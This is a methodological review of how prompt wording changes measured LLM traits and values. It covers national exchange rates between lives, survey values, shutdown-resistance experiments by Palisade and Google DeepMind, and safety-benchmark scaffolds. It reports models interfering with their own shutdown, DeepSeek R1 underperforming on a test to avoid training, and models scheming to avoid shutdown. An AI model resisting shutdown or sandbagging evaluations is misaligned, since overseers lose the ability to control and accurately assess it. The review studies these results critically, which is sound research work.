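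A score can also stay nearly the same while behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms over long conversations. For the strongest symptoms, the models' own ratings rose by 0.20 points between the 6th and 18th turns, while observers' ratings of the conversations fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, personas made openness scores much more reproducible but did not comparably improve how well the models' answers matched their behaviour. To learn whether a model will be patient with users, a researcher would therefore do better to watch it deal with difficult ones than to find a prompt that gives a steady agreeableness score.

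## Preferences between human lives, countries and cultures

In a personality questionnaire, a model describes itself. Researchers can instead ask it to choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times and infer its values from the choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this method to argue that language models have coherent values of their own, some of them alarming. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

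### From choices to exchange rates

Each prompt describes two outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asks which the model would prefer. The model must respond with only "A" or "B", so it cannot answer that the two are equal. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the two outcomes to cancel out any tendency to answer "A".

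They then looked for a single scale that would explain all of a model's choices. Each outcome has a score on this scale, called its utility, which varies somewhat from one choice to the next. If outcome x has an average utility of μx and a variance of σx², the model chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages are 1.0 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 69% of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best match the observed choices.

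Such a scale also predicts choices left out of the fitting, and does so better for larger models, which is evidence that their preferences are coherent. Cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% of triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting on seven newer models and correctly predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices, including 93% of those about countries. However, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found more cycles than random noise around one ranking could explain, in every combination of model and data it tested. These findings are compatible, because a single ranking can predict most choices correctly and still miss a pattern in the rest.

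To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Here b is the utility of one life, and a measures how quickly utility rises with the number of lives. If the curves for Japan and the United States have the same slope a, one Japanese life is worth

N = exp((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a)

The exchange rate between American lives and those of another country depends on how sensitive the model is to the number of lives (a) as well as on how it ranks the countries (b). A gap of 0.46 between the two values of b gives a rate of 1.6 when a is 1, but a rate of 10 when a is 0.2. A model that barely distinguishes between saving one life and saving ten will produce extreme exchange rates from a small difference between countries.

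### Small changes in wording

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the prompt affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They asked the questions in seven languages, altered capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, and rephrased the question. They also replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the question after a long, unrelated programming task. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated.

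These checks support the broad ordering of outcomes more than the exchange rates. The outcomes ranged from a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact, so any prompt that yields a sensible order will give a high correlation. If utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across outcomes, and a rewording shifts each one at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between the two versions would still be 0.98. But if a is 0.2, a shift of 0.2 in b for one country changes its exchange rates by a factor of 2.7. The checks compared only the utilities, and every version of the prompt still forced a choice.

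Other researchers have also found that small changes to the prompt matter little for some preferences. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measures how language models trade off conflicting economic goals. One of its tests measures patience, the willingness to wait for a later reward. The patience score hardly changed across 36 variants of the prompt.

Fish and colleagues also report two scores that help readers judge whether a measured preference is meaningful. The reliability score measures how consistent a model's choices are, and the competency score measures how well it handles a similar task with one clear objective. Most recent models did well on both. Patience may also be unusually steady to measure, because a model can use interest rates to compare rewards at different dates but has no such standard way to compare lives in different countries.

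### The same choice inside a writing task

A model's preferences between countries, like its political views, matter mostly in what it writes for users. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) therefore varied the deployment context, meaning the task in which a question is embedded. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices, either while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no such task. They could write up to 768 tokens (a few hundred words) before answering "A" or "B".

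In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or "cooler people", and two concerned democracy and life expectancy. For each model and question, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether choices differed between each pair of contexts, and they found a significant difference in 37% of the 300 tests.

They compared the effect of changing the context with the effect of rewording the prompts, using Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), and rewording did in 3 of 30 (10%). Changing the temperature made a significant difference in 8 of 150 (5%), about what chance would produce. Rewording moved a country by an average of 0.36 places in the ranking, and changing the context moved it by 1.03, although the second average covers only the four questions of taste,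 where answers were less stable. Context therefore mattered considerably more than rewording, but the evidence comes from one model, one alternative wording of each prompt, and country rankings rather than exchange rates.

An earlier audit by Kerche, Zook and Graham concluded that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North, broadly the richer countries. On the questions of taste, however, the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models leaned towards the Global South. Compared with their own averages, all five models shifted towards the South when writing a video script and towards the North when asked the bare question with no writing task. Researchers who ask only the bare question, as most do, will therefore tend to overstate how much a model favours richer countries in other settings.

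Trhlik and colleagues then repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes in six domains, including money, animal welfare and human life. The broad ordering hardly changed, and the rank correlation between contexts averaged 0.96. The order within a domain was less stable, because outcomes of the same kind have similar utilities and a small shift can reorder them. The human life outcomes were deaths averted and healthy years added in seven world regions. For these outcomes, the rank correlation between the two most different contexts averaged 0.71 across the five models and was only 0.42 for Qwen.

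They measured exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five contexts, then compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models.

| Model | Country comparisons with a significant difference (of 60) | Outcome ranks that differed significantly between contexts | Average shift in rank (of 50) | Largest exchange rate divided by smallest (median pair) |
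|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 12% | 2.7 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 17% | 1.5 | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 29% | 3.0 | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 18% | 2.9 | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 33% | 2.6 | 3.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most context-sensitive model on three of these four measures, but outcomes moved further in the rankings of three other models. Small shifts are easier to detect in a model that answers consistently, so counts of significant differences may partly reflect Claude's consistency. Its ordering of the human life outcomes was the most stable of the five models, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two most different contexts.

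The factor of 2.47 compares the extremes of five contexts, so chance inflates it, as in the anchoring example. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. The 2.47 figure is also a ratio of utilities, not of numbers of lives as Mazeika and colleagues defined them. The two ratios would be equal only if saving two lives were worth exactly twice as much as saving one, but Mazeika and colleagues used logarithmic utility curves.

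Context has an effect whether or not the model writes before answering, but writing first can change the size of that effect. When Qwen had to answer immediately, as in the original study, its median factor fell from 2.33 to 1.36. In the country experiment, removing the writing step from Llama 3.3 70B instead raised the number of significant differences from 22 to 41 out of 60.

A model writing a Reddit post may simply be giving the opinion of a typical Reddit user. In that case, changing the context changes the question, which a paraphrase does not do, so a different answer is not inconsistent. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in preference from a change in what the model infers the user wants. They argue that their conclusion holds either way, which is true for anyone relying on a safety test. In the school essay context, for six of seven world regions,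 Claude ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the video script context and for none in the other three contexts.

### National values in surveys

Researchers also compare models' answers to opinion surveys with those of people in different countries, to find out whose values a model shares. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much such comparisons depend on the answer format. They gave five models 180 survey questions, such as "How important is religion in your life?", each with four options. They varied whether "very important" came first or last, and whether the model had to reply with the number of an option or its full text.

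They scaled the answers from 0 to 1 and compared the resulting shifts with the standard deviation between 15 countries, which was 0.114. Both changes of format often moved a model's answers by more than that. Neighbouring options are 0.33 apart on this scale, so an average shift of 0.114 is equivalent to about one answer in three moving by one option. Because national averages lie close together, a shift of this size can change which country a model appears to resemble.

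Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences in a hiring task. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked models to rate them. When the models had to explain their reasoning first, their ratings shifted by between 0.015 and 0.770, depending on the cultural dimension. Rating scales with four, five or six points gave much more similar results, with effects between 0.031 and 0.088, though the researchers calculated these effects somewhat differently.

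Telling a model to answer as a person from a particular country did not bring its answers close to those of people there. With one published prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. The comparison is harsh, because a real person's answers would also be further from the national averages than those averages are from each other, but the choice of prompt still changed the result by a factor of about three.

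### Adding a neutral option

Khan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o's ranking of lives came from the forced choice. They asked it to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of the 11 countries in the original exchange rates. One version used a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. The other used a four-point scale with no midpoint, so the model had to favour one person at least somewhat.

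On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time, so every country scored exactly 0.5. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, but some ranking would appear by chance. Each comparison was run three times in each order, so each country's score averages 60 answers. If GPT-4o had chosen at random between the two middle options, the highest and lowest scores would have differed by about 0.07.

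This experiment is not a direct replication, because Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of fitting utilities, as they point out. They also compared only one life with one life, while the exchange rates depend on choices between different numbers of lives. They showed that GPT-4o does not volunteer a preference between two people who differ only in nationality, but did not test whether it would save one Japanese person rather than five Americans.

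The midpoint probably made such a difference because the model had little other basis for choosing. Two cover letters differ in content, so a model can base its preference on that content whatever scale the researcher uses. This may be why the number of points mattered so little for cover letters.

### Indifferent or unwilling to say

If GPT-4o has no real preference between nationalities, forcing it to choose creates an apparent one, and offering a neutral option removes it. But GPT-4o might have a preference that it does not state when it can give a neutral answer instead. Developers train chat models to avoid offensive statements, and "no preference" is the safe answer to a question about whose life matters more. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked outright.

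They also argue that models can express indifference in a forced choice by giving the same letter when the options are swapped. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns the repeated "A" into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. On this view, the original prompt already allowed a neutral answer, and GPT-4o would have given it if it were indifferent between countries.

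This argument answers the objection that the ranking is only a habit of picking one letter, but it does not show that the preference is strong. When nothing else distinguishes the options, a slight preference can settle every forced choice, and the model will choose as consistently as one with a strong preference. To test the preference's strength, researchers would need to check whether the model still acts on it when doing so means giving something up.

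Researchers could find out by keeping the neutral option and making the numbers unequal:

| What the model values | One Japanese or one American life | One Japanese or five American lives |
|---|---|---|
| All lives equally | No preference | Five American lives |
| Nationality, but only as a tie-breaker | No preference, or the Japanese life if forced | Five American lives |
| One Japanese life as much as ten American lives, and says so | The Japanese life | The Japanese life |
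| The same, but avoids saying so | No preference | No preference, or five American lives |

The result from Khan and colleagues rules out only the third row. If GPT-4o also answered "no preference" when choosing between five lives and one, it could not be treating all lives equally, and avoidance would be a better explanation. If it chose the five, it would not be acting on a ten-to-one exchange rate, at least when asked directly.

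Some evidence suggests that models do not automatically take an opt-out when offered one. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models selection problems with a "none of the above" option. None of the models chose it when a solution existed. When no solution existed, so that "none of the above" was correct, three models chose it 56% to 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%. But these problems had correct answers and gave models no reason to be diplomatic, so the results are weak evidence about how models answer questions on human lives.

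A model that conceals a preference might choose the five American lives too. To detect a concealed preference, researchers would need tasks in which nobody asks about preferences. For example, they could have a model divide medical supplies between hospitals in two countries, then swap the countries and keep every other detail the same. If the forced-choice ranking predicted which hospital got more, the ranking would reflect more than how the model answers questionnaires.

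Evidence on the link between models' preferences and their behavior is mixed. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found orderly choices in newer models but reports a "utility-behavior gap" in its subtitle.

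Until researchers run such tests on choices between lives, they can at least report how often a model declines to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds the answers "Equal" and "Depends" to the two possible actions in a set of moral dilemmas. It ranks a model's values using only the decisive answers and reports the share of neutral answers separately. This method would give a neutral share of 100% and no ranking for GPT-4o's five-point ratings of lives in 11 countries.

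## Resistance to being shut down

The studies of preferences recorded which option a model picked. Researchers can also give a model a task and a computer to do it on, and record what it does. One widely reported finding of this kind is that some models interfered when their machine was about to shut down. People would struggle to stop a harmful AI system that did this reliably, so it matters whether the finding reflects a disposition of the models or the wording of the experiment.

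### A shutdown notice during a task

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran the experiment at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, and report it in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. They gave each model a series of maths problems and a command for fetching the next one. Partway through, a notice told the model that using the command again would shut down the machine. If the model allowed the shutdown, it could not finish the problems. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown and was able to carry on.

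The experiments included more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and several models interfered with shutdown at least some of the time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical paper that examines the results in detail, reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when the prompt did not ask them to allow shutdown.

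The researchers then added such an instruction to the user's message. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate dropped to 2% only when they wrote that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system message than when it was in the user's message. This surprised them, since developers generally intend the system message to carry more weight. The highest rate of resistance despite an explicit instruction was 97%, well above Grok 4's 72%, so it probably comes from a version with the instruction in the system message.

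The 95% confidence interval for that figure is narrow (96% to 98%), but it accounts only for chance differences between runs of a single configuration. Strengthening the instruction changed Grok 4's rate by 70 percentage points.

### The Google DeepMind rerun

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a stricter measure of compliance than Palisade's. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action after the notice was to request another problem, which triggered the shutdown. If the model explored its environment first or tried to submit its answers early, the team counted the run as a failure.

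In 1,000 runs without advance warning, Gemini complied 7% of the time. Many kinds of harmless delay also counted as failures, so Gemini did not necessarily interfere in the other 93%. When the user's message warned that a shutdown notice might appear and told Gemini to comply, compliance rose to 84%.

The team then read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before acting. Whenever it failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or at least save its progress. It also often wrote that the notice might be part of the puzzle. With the warning, the number of failures in which it did so fell from about 310 to about 140, but their share of all failures rose from 33% to 89%. The warning therefore seems to have removed mainly the failures in which Gemini did not question the notice. The team does not report how often Gemini expressed this suspicion when it complied,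 so it is hard to say how far the suspicion caused the failures.

In the next version, the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, and Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so again in another 1,000 when the researchers told it that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. They also ran both versions 500 times on o3 and on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown. (No failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and none in 500 with up to 0.6%.)

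As a control, the team went back to the original instructions but sent the shutdown request after the model had submitted its answers, so the task and the shutdown no longer conflicted. All three models complied every time.

Besides changing the order of priorities, the clarified prompt told the model to keep requesting problems. This was added because Gemini had sometimes issued no command, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Under the strict measure, the team had counted those cases as failures. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from telling Gemini how to comply.

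This may also help explain why the two groups got different results. In Google DeepMind's version of the experiment, Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than Google DeepMind's own. Both groups had told models that shutdown took priority, so part of the difference must come from the wording or from the added explanation of what to do.

A small independent test supports the same conclusion. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week project that tested o4-mini using Palisade's code and less strict measure. With Palisade's instruction in the system message, the model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of 1,000 runs in Palisade's report. The write-up attributes the gap to the smaller sample, though a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, o4-mini resisted in none of 100 runs.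 These prompts changed the system message, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so the test cannot show which change mattered.

None of these reruns included Grok 4, the model that had resisted Palisade's instructions most persistently. Thorstad argues that the problem is largely that one model. This is a fair reading of the results with the instruction in the user's message, but the 23.4% for o4-mini shows that other models also resisted when the instruction was in the system message.

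### Why a clarification is not a paraphrase

Most of the rewordings in the political and personality studies were paraphrases, meant to leave the question unchanged. If a model's extraversion score depends on whether the scale starts with "strongly agree", the measurement is faulty. The clarified shutdown prompt changed the question, so its result does not mean that the original finding failed a robustness check.

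A perfectly obedient assistant would act the same way under any two paraphrases of a prompt, which gives one way to tell paraphrases from changes to the task. If a prompt asks the assistant to finish some problems and a notice then announces a shutdown, it has to guess which the user cares about more, and it might reasonably try to save its work. If the prompt says that shutdown takes priority, the only correct action is to allow it. Adding that instruction therefore changes the test from how a model resolves a conflict the user left open to whether it follows a clear order.

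| What the prompt says about shutdown | What the prompt tests | Gemini 2.5 Pro: did not comply at once | Grok 4: interfered and carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing before the notice | How the model settles the conflict by itself | 93% | 88–95% |
| Allow it | Whether the model accepts an exception to its task | 16% | 72% |
| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | The same, with the conflict spelled out | Not tested | 67% |
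| It takes priority over everything else | Whether the model follows an explicit ranking | 0% | 2% |

The two results columns use different measures, so values are best compared within a column. The range in the first row covers Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 together.

The second row is the hardest to classify. Google DeepMind calls the instructions ambiguous here too, because the prompt still asks for the answers to the problems. But people normally read "if this happens, allow it" as an exception to their other instructions. Ambiguity is therefore a good explanation for the first row but a weaker one for Grok 4's 72% in the second.

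Moving the instruction to the system message keeps its wording but makes the developer its source. An obedient assistant should comply at least as often, so this is a fair test of robustness, but the models complied less often. Unclear priorities do not obviously explain the drop. One guess is that models give less weight to an instruction that is separate from the task it limits.

These distinctions matter when counting the prompts under which a finding holds. Suppose a researcher counts the finding as holding if Grok 4 resists in more than half of the runs. It then holds in three of the four rows, or 75%. As in the earlier example of a padded multiverse, extra paraphrases can move this share either way. Replacing the last row with ten wordings that all give the same result would lower it to 23%, and doing the same with the first row would raise it to 92%.

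Such a count is informative only within a row, where the correct action stays the same across wordings. Pooling the rows would combine options that estimate different effects, which Del Giudice and Gangestad object to. A researcher could write 20 paraphrases for each row, report each of the four rates with its spread, and treat the decline from row to row as a separate result.

### What a rate of zero leaves open

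Google DeepMind concludes that the models' behaviour is too sensitive to instructions for this experiment to provide much evidence of self-preservation as a goal in itself. It acknowledges that neither group's results rule out a mild preference, and that resistance might return in a modified environment. It worries mainly about accidents in which unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

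Palisade's own account is closer to this than the press coverage was. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025) reported that models may be developing a "survival drive". But in their paper's title, Schlatter and colleagues attribute the resistance to incomplete tasks, and the control without a conflict supports them. A model that valued its survival would have as much reason to resist after handing in its answers as before.

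The remaining disagreement is about what it means that an instruction can stop the behaviour. In a reply below the Google DeepMind post, a critic appealed to instrumental convergence, the idea that some steps, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. On this view, the models worked out that a shutdown would prevent them from finishing the task, and acted on that reasoning. Current models also give a lot of weight to explicit instructions, so a sufficiently clear one overrides the reasoning. The critic argued that the instruction's effect does not show the reasoning was absent, and that developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful step that might help with a task.

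One of the post's authors answered by separating two claims. The narrow claim is that a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from completing a particular task. The general claim is that training has made models preserve themselves whenever they have the choice. The author thought that the narrow claim, together with instruction-following, explained all the results, and no longer considered the experiment evidence for the general claim. The critic did not accept the distinction, arguing that if a model can rediscover in each new task that staying on is useful, it will avoid shutdown in many situations without any lasting desire to survive.

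So the two sides largely agree about what happened but disagree about what to expect from more capable models given longer tasks. Changing the prompt in this experiment could not settle that disagreement.

The critic is right about the logic, though. When a strong instruction reduces resistance to zero, we learn only that the tendency to resist was weaker than the instruction, and it could have been either faint or fairly strong. This limits what we can learn from telling Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced, because the team added that detail only to the prompt that already produced full compliance. Adding it to the version with 84% compliance could have revealed a mild preference for survival. In 2025, Palisade's researchers tried something similar by telling models under a weaker instruction that they would never run again. Resistance rose, but the researchers thought the models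 had probably recognised the scenario as fictional.

The graded instructions are more informative than the zero result. A plain request was enough for GPT-5, while Grok 4 needed the strongest version. Grok 4 may have a stronger tendency to avoid shutdown, or it may be worse at following any instruction that interferes with its task. Researchers could test which explanation is right by replacing the shutdown with a harmless interruption, such as an instruction to stop after the third problem and discard the answers. If Grok 4 ignored that instruction just as often, its behaviour would have little to do with shutdown.

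Thorstad raises two further limits that rewording the prompt would not remove. The experiment used a single arithmetic task, and a model that kept running would have caused no harm. Using the results to predict whether an AI system would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe therefore requires a large extrapolation.

### Clarified prompts in other scenarios

In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya turn the Google DeepMind approach into a general check. They conclude that a behaviour was probably an artefact of unclear instructions if clarifying the task's priorities eliminates it. They illustrate the check with Palisade's experiment, then apply it to deliberate underperformance.

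In their scenario, a model takes an arithmetic test to determine whether its developers can deploy it. It then reads that models scoring above 50% will not be deployed and will undergo training to remove what they know. DeepSeek R1, which can score nearly 100%, scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. In its written reasoning, R1 often quoted the line about determining whether it could be deployed and took it to mean that the developers wanted a low score, so what looks like self-preservation may have been an attempt to comply. After Gerson and Aditya revised the prompt, the share of runs with these low scores fell from 60.5% to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to 0% for o3.

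They conclude that confusion explains the underperformance entirely, but their revisions also suggested that models should disregard the passage about consequences. One version labelled the passage as something for developers that models should ignore. Another moved it to a list of past changes, with a note that the developers had removed it so that models would not see it. A model that did care about being deployed might also have stopped underperforming if it followed these suggestions.

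The same group acknowledges this difficulty in a companion post, *Why Did My Model Do That?*. The group describes changing the prompt as by far its most effective way to test an explanation, but asks how researchers can know what a given change alters. It is also less confident about o3, because it could not read that model's full reasoning.

The Fortune article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes research that Google DeepMind published in early March 2026 on scenarios in which models schemed to avoid shutdown. Many of the prompts had stressed the importance of achieving the model's goal. Without that language, the risk of scheming or sabotage dropped to almost nothing. According to Kahn, the researchers also found that such language almost never appears in the prompts that businesses use. A drop after removing language is better evidence against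 a general tendency to scheme than a drop after clarifying an instruction, because the shorter prompt contains no new order that could be suppressing the tendency.

Models can still resist shutdown often when the prompt lacks that language. Kahn also reports on a study, led by Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, in which the prompts did not stress the importance of the task. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 1% of runs when it was alone, but in 31% on average when the scenario included information about another AI model. In February 2026, Palisade Research presented a version of its experiment that used a robot. Instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

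How much these results count against the original finding depends on the claim it is used to support. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, a 2025 appeal for donations, describes most current research on model behaviour as producing existence proofs, which show that a model can behave in a certain way under certain conditions. One prompt is enough for an existence proof, and results from other prompts cannot refute it. But people can easily leave out the conditions when they repeat the result. The same appeal quotes a US congressman telling a House hearing, with reference to Palisade, that "the AI has chosen on occasion to further its goals" over those of its programmers. To support this claim about AI in general, researchers would need to know how often resistance occurs across the instructions people actually give. Palisade plans to vary prompts, environments and model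 versions systematically to find out when such behaviour occurs.

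## Safety benchmark scores under different answer formats and scoring rules

AI developers often report a model's safety as its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Unlike the shutdown experiments, a benchmark comes with its questions already written, but researchers still decide whether the model picks from a list of options or writes its own answer, and what counts as a pass. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports how much such decisions change the scores of six leading models.

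### Four benchmarks and three scaffolds

Gringras set out to study scaffolds, programs that wrap a model and pass it parts of a task. Companies often deploy models inside scaffolds, but benchmarks usually test them without one. Gringras preregistered the study, committing publicly to hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting the data. A later addendum replaced the original sycophancy questions because they tested knowledge about AI rather than the tendency to agree with users.

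Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model can reason in steps and use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and then combines the results. This produced 60,112 scored answers after exclusions. The last three columns show how each scaffold changed the share of safe answers, in percentage points:

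| Benchmark | A safe answer | Safe when asked directly | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | Avoids stereotypes and follows the passage | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Is true | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | Resists the user's stated opinion | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | Helps with harmless requests, refuses harmful ones | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

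Across all four benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

Part of the map-reduce loss came from an unintended change of answer format. When a model split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the options. In runs that Gringras traced, 75 of 150 original questions contained options, but only 8 of the 423 sub-questions did. Gringras then put the options back for five models on 200 questions. Four recovered 40% to 91% of their loss, but Llama 4 recovered nothing.

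### The same questions with and without options

Gringras then gave five of the models 220 questions in two formats, multiple choice and open-ended. The control questions covered facts about AI and general knowledge (from the MMLU benchmark).

| Questions | Number | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
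| Bias | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format also changed which model scored highest. On the multiple-choice sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion 57% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 42%. On the open-ended versions, Opus resisted 75% of the time and GPT-5.2 60%.

However, the two formats were also scored differently. A program read the chosen letter in multiple-choice answers, while a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged open-ended ones. A lenient judge could therefore have produced some of the gain. The judge was evidently not lenient on every benchmark, since MMLU scores fell, but it had separate instructions for each one. Another model checked 30 of the open-ended bias answers and found none that the judge had wrongly passed, but that sample is too small to rule out leniency. If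 the judge had wrongly passed 5% of the answers, enough to explain the whole difference on bias, a sample of 30 would still contain no errors 21% of the time.

Anyone comparing published scores from the two formats faces the same problem whether the difference comes from the answers or from the judge. The cause matters more for claims about the models themselves, such as the claim that seeing an agreeable option makes them more sycophantic. To test that claim, Gringras would need to use the same judge for both formats.

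### What the two specification curves varied

Gringras checked the scaffold results with two specification curves. The primary curve combined three choices:

- **Benchmarks:** all four, all but sycophancy, or all but the refusal benchmark.
- **Models:** all six, all but Opus, or all but DeepSeek.
- **Unreadable answers:** count them as unsafe or leave them out.

Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer (the ratio of safe to unsafe answers) in all 18 specifications. The median odds ratio was 0.62, a 38% reduction. A broader, exploratory specification curve varied nine choices across five models. Of its 384 specifications, 256 included map-reduce. The odds fell in 249 of these (97%), significantly in 233 (91%).

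Gringras did not correct either curve for the number of tests. The preregistered plan was to run 1,000 to 2,000 specifications with 500 permutations, but the published curves have no joint test. This hardly matters for map-reduce, whose p-value in the main analysis was below 10⁻⁵⁶. The two smaller effects are less secure, because their uncorrected p-values there were 0.009 and 0.010, and a simple correction for 18 tests would require a value below 0.003.

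The primary curve nevertheless shows a significant effect for the multi-agent scaffold in 15 of 18 specifications and for ReAct in 12. These counts depend on how the standard errors are calculated, which neither curve varied. In the first version of the plot, Gringras did not account for the same questions recurring across models and scaffolds. Correcting this made 13 more results significant. Two of them were increases in safety under ReAct, so ReAct's 12 significant results are not all in the same direction.

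The primary curve was an easy test of the map-reduce finding because of which benchmarks it left out. Map-reduce did not lower the overall score on either sycophancy or refusals, so dropping one of them could only make the average loss larger. Judging by the figures for each benchmark, the loss would have shrunk from about 7 points to about 2 if Gringras had dropped TruthfulQA instead. Leaving out Opus and DeepSeek made the test harder, because those models had the largest losses.

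The multi-agent result depends even more on the mix of benchmarks. Dropping the bias questions would turn its average loss of 0.8 points into a gain of about 2.3. The multi-agent scaffold significantly improved safety in 74.2% of specifications in the exploratory curve, although safety declined slightly but significantly in the main analysis.

### Opposite movements behind an average of zero

Averaging over models can hide just as much as averaging over benchmarks. Map-reduce seemed to have no effect on sycophancy, where the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion rose from 33.8% to 34.2%. The individual models moved a great deal:

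| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |

A researcher who left out Opus would have found an average gain of 4.8 points and might have recommended map-reduce as a remedy for sycophancy. Leaving out Llama 4 instead would have produced an average loss of 4.1 points. Each average comes from nearly 2,000 answers per condition, so both results would probably have been statistically significant.

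Researchers can easily have to exclude a model for reasons unrelated to the results. Gringras had to exclude Gemini 3 Pro from this benchmark because an older version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered the questions instead. A sixth model with a large score change in either direction would have moved the average change away from zero.

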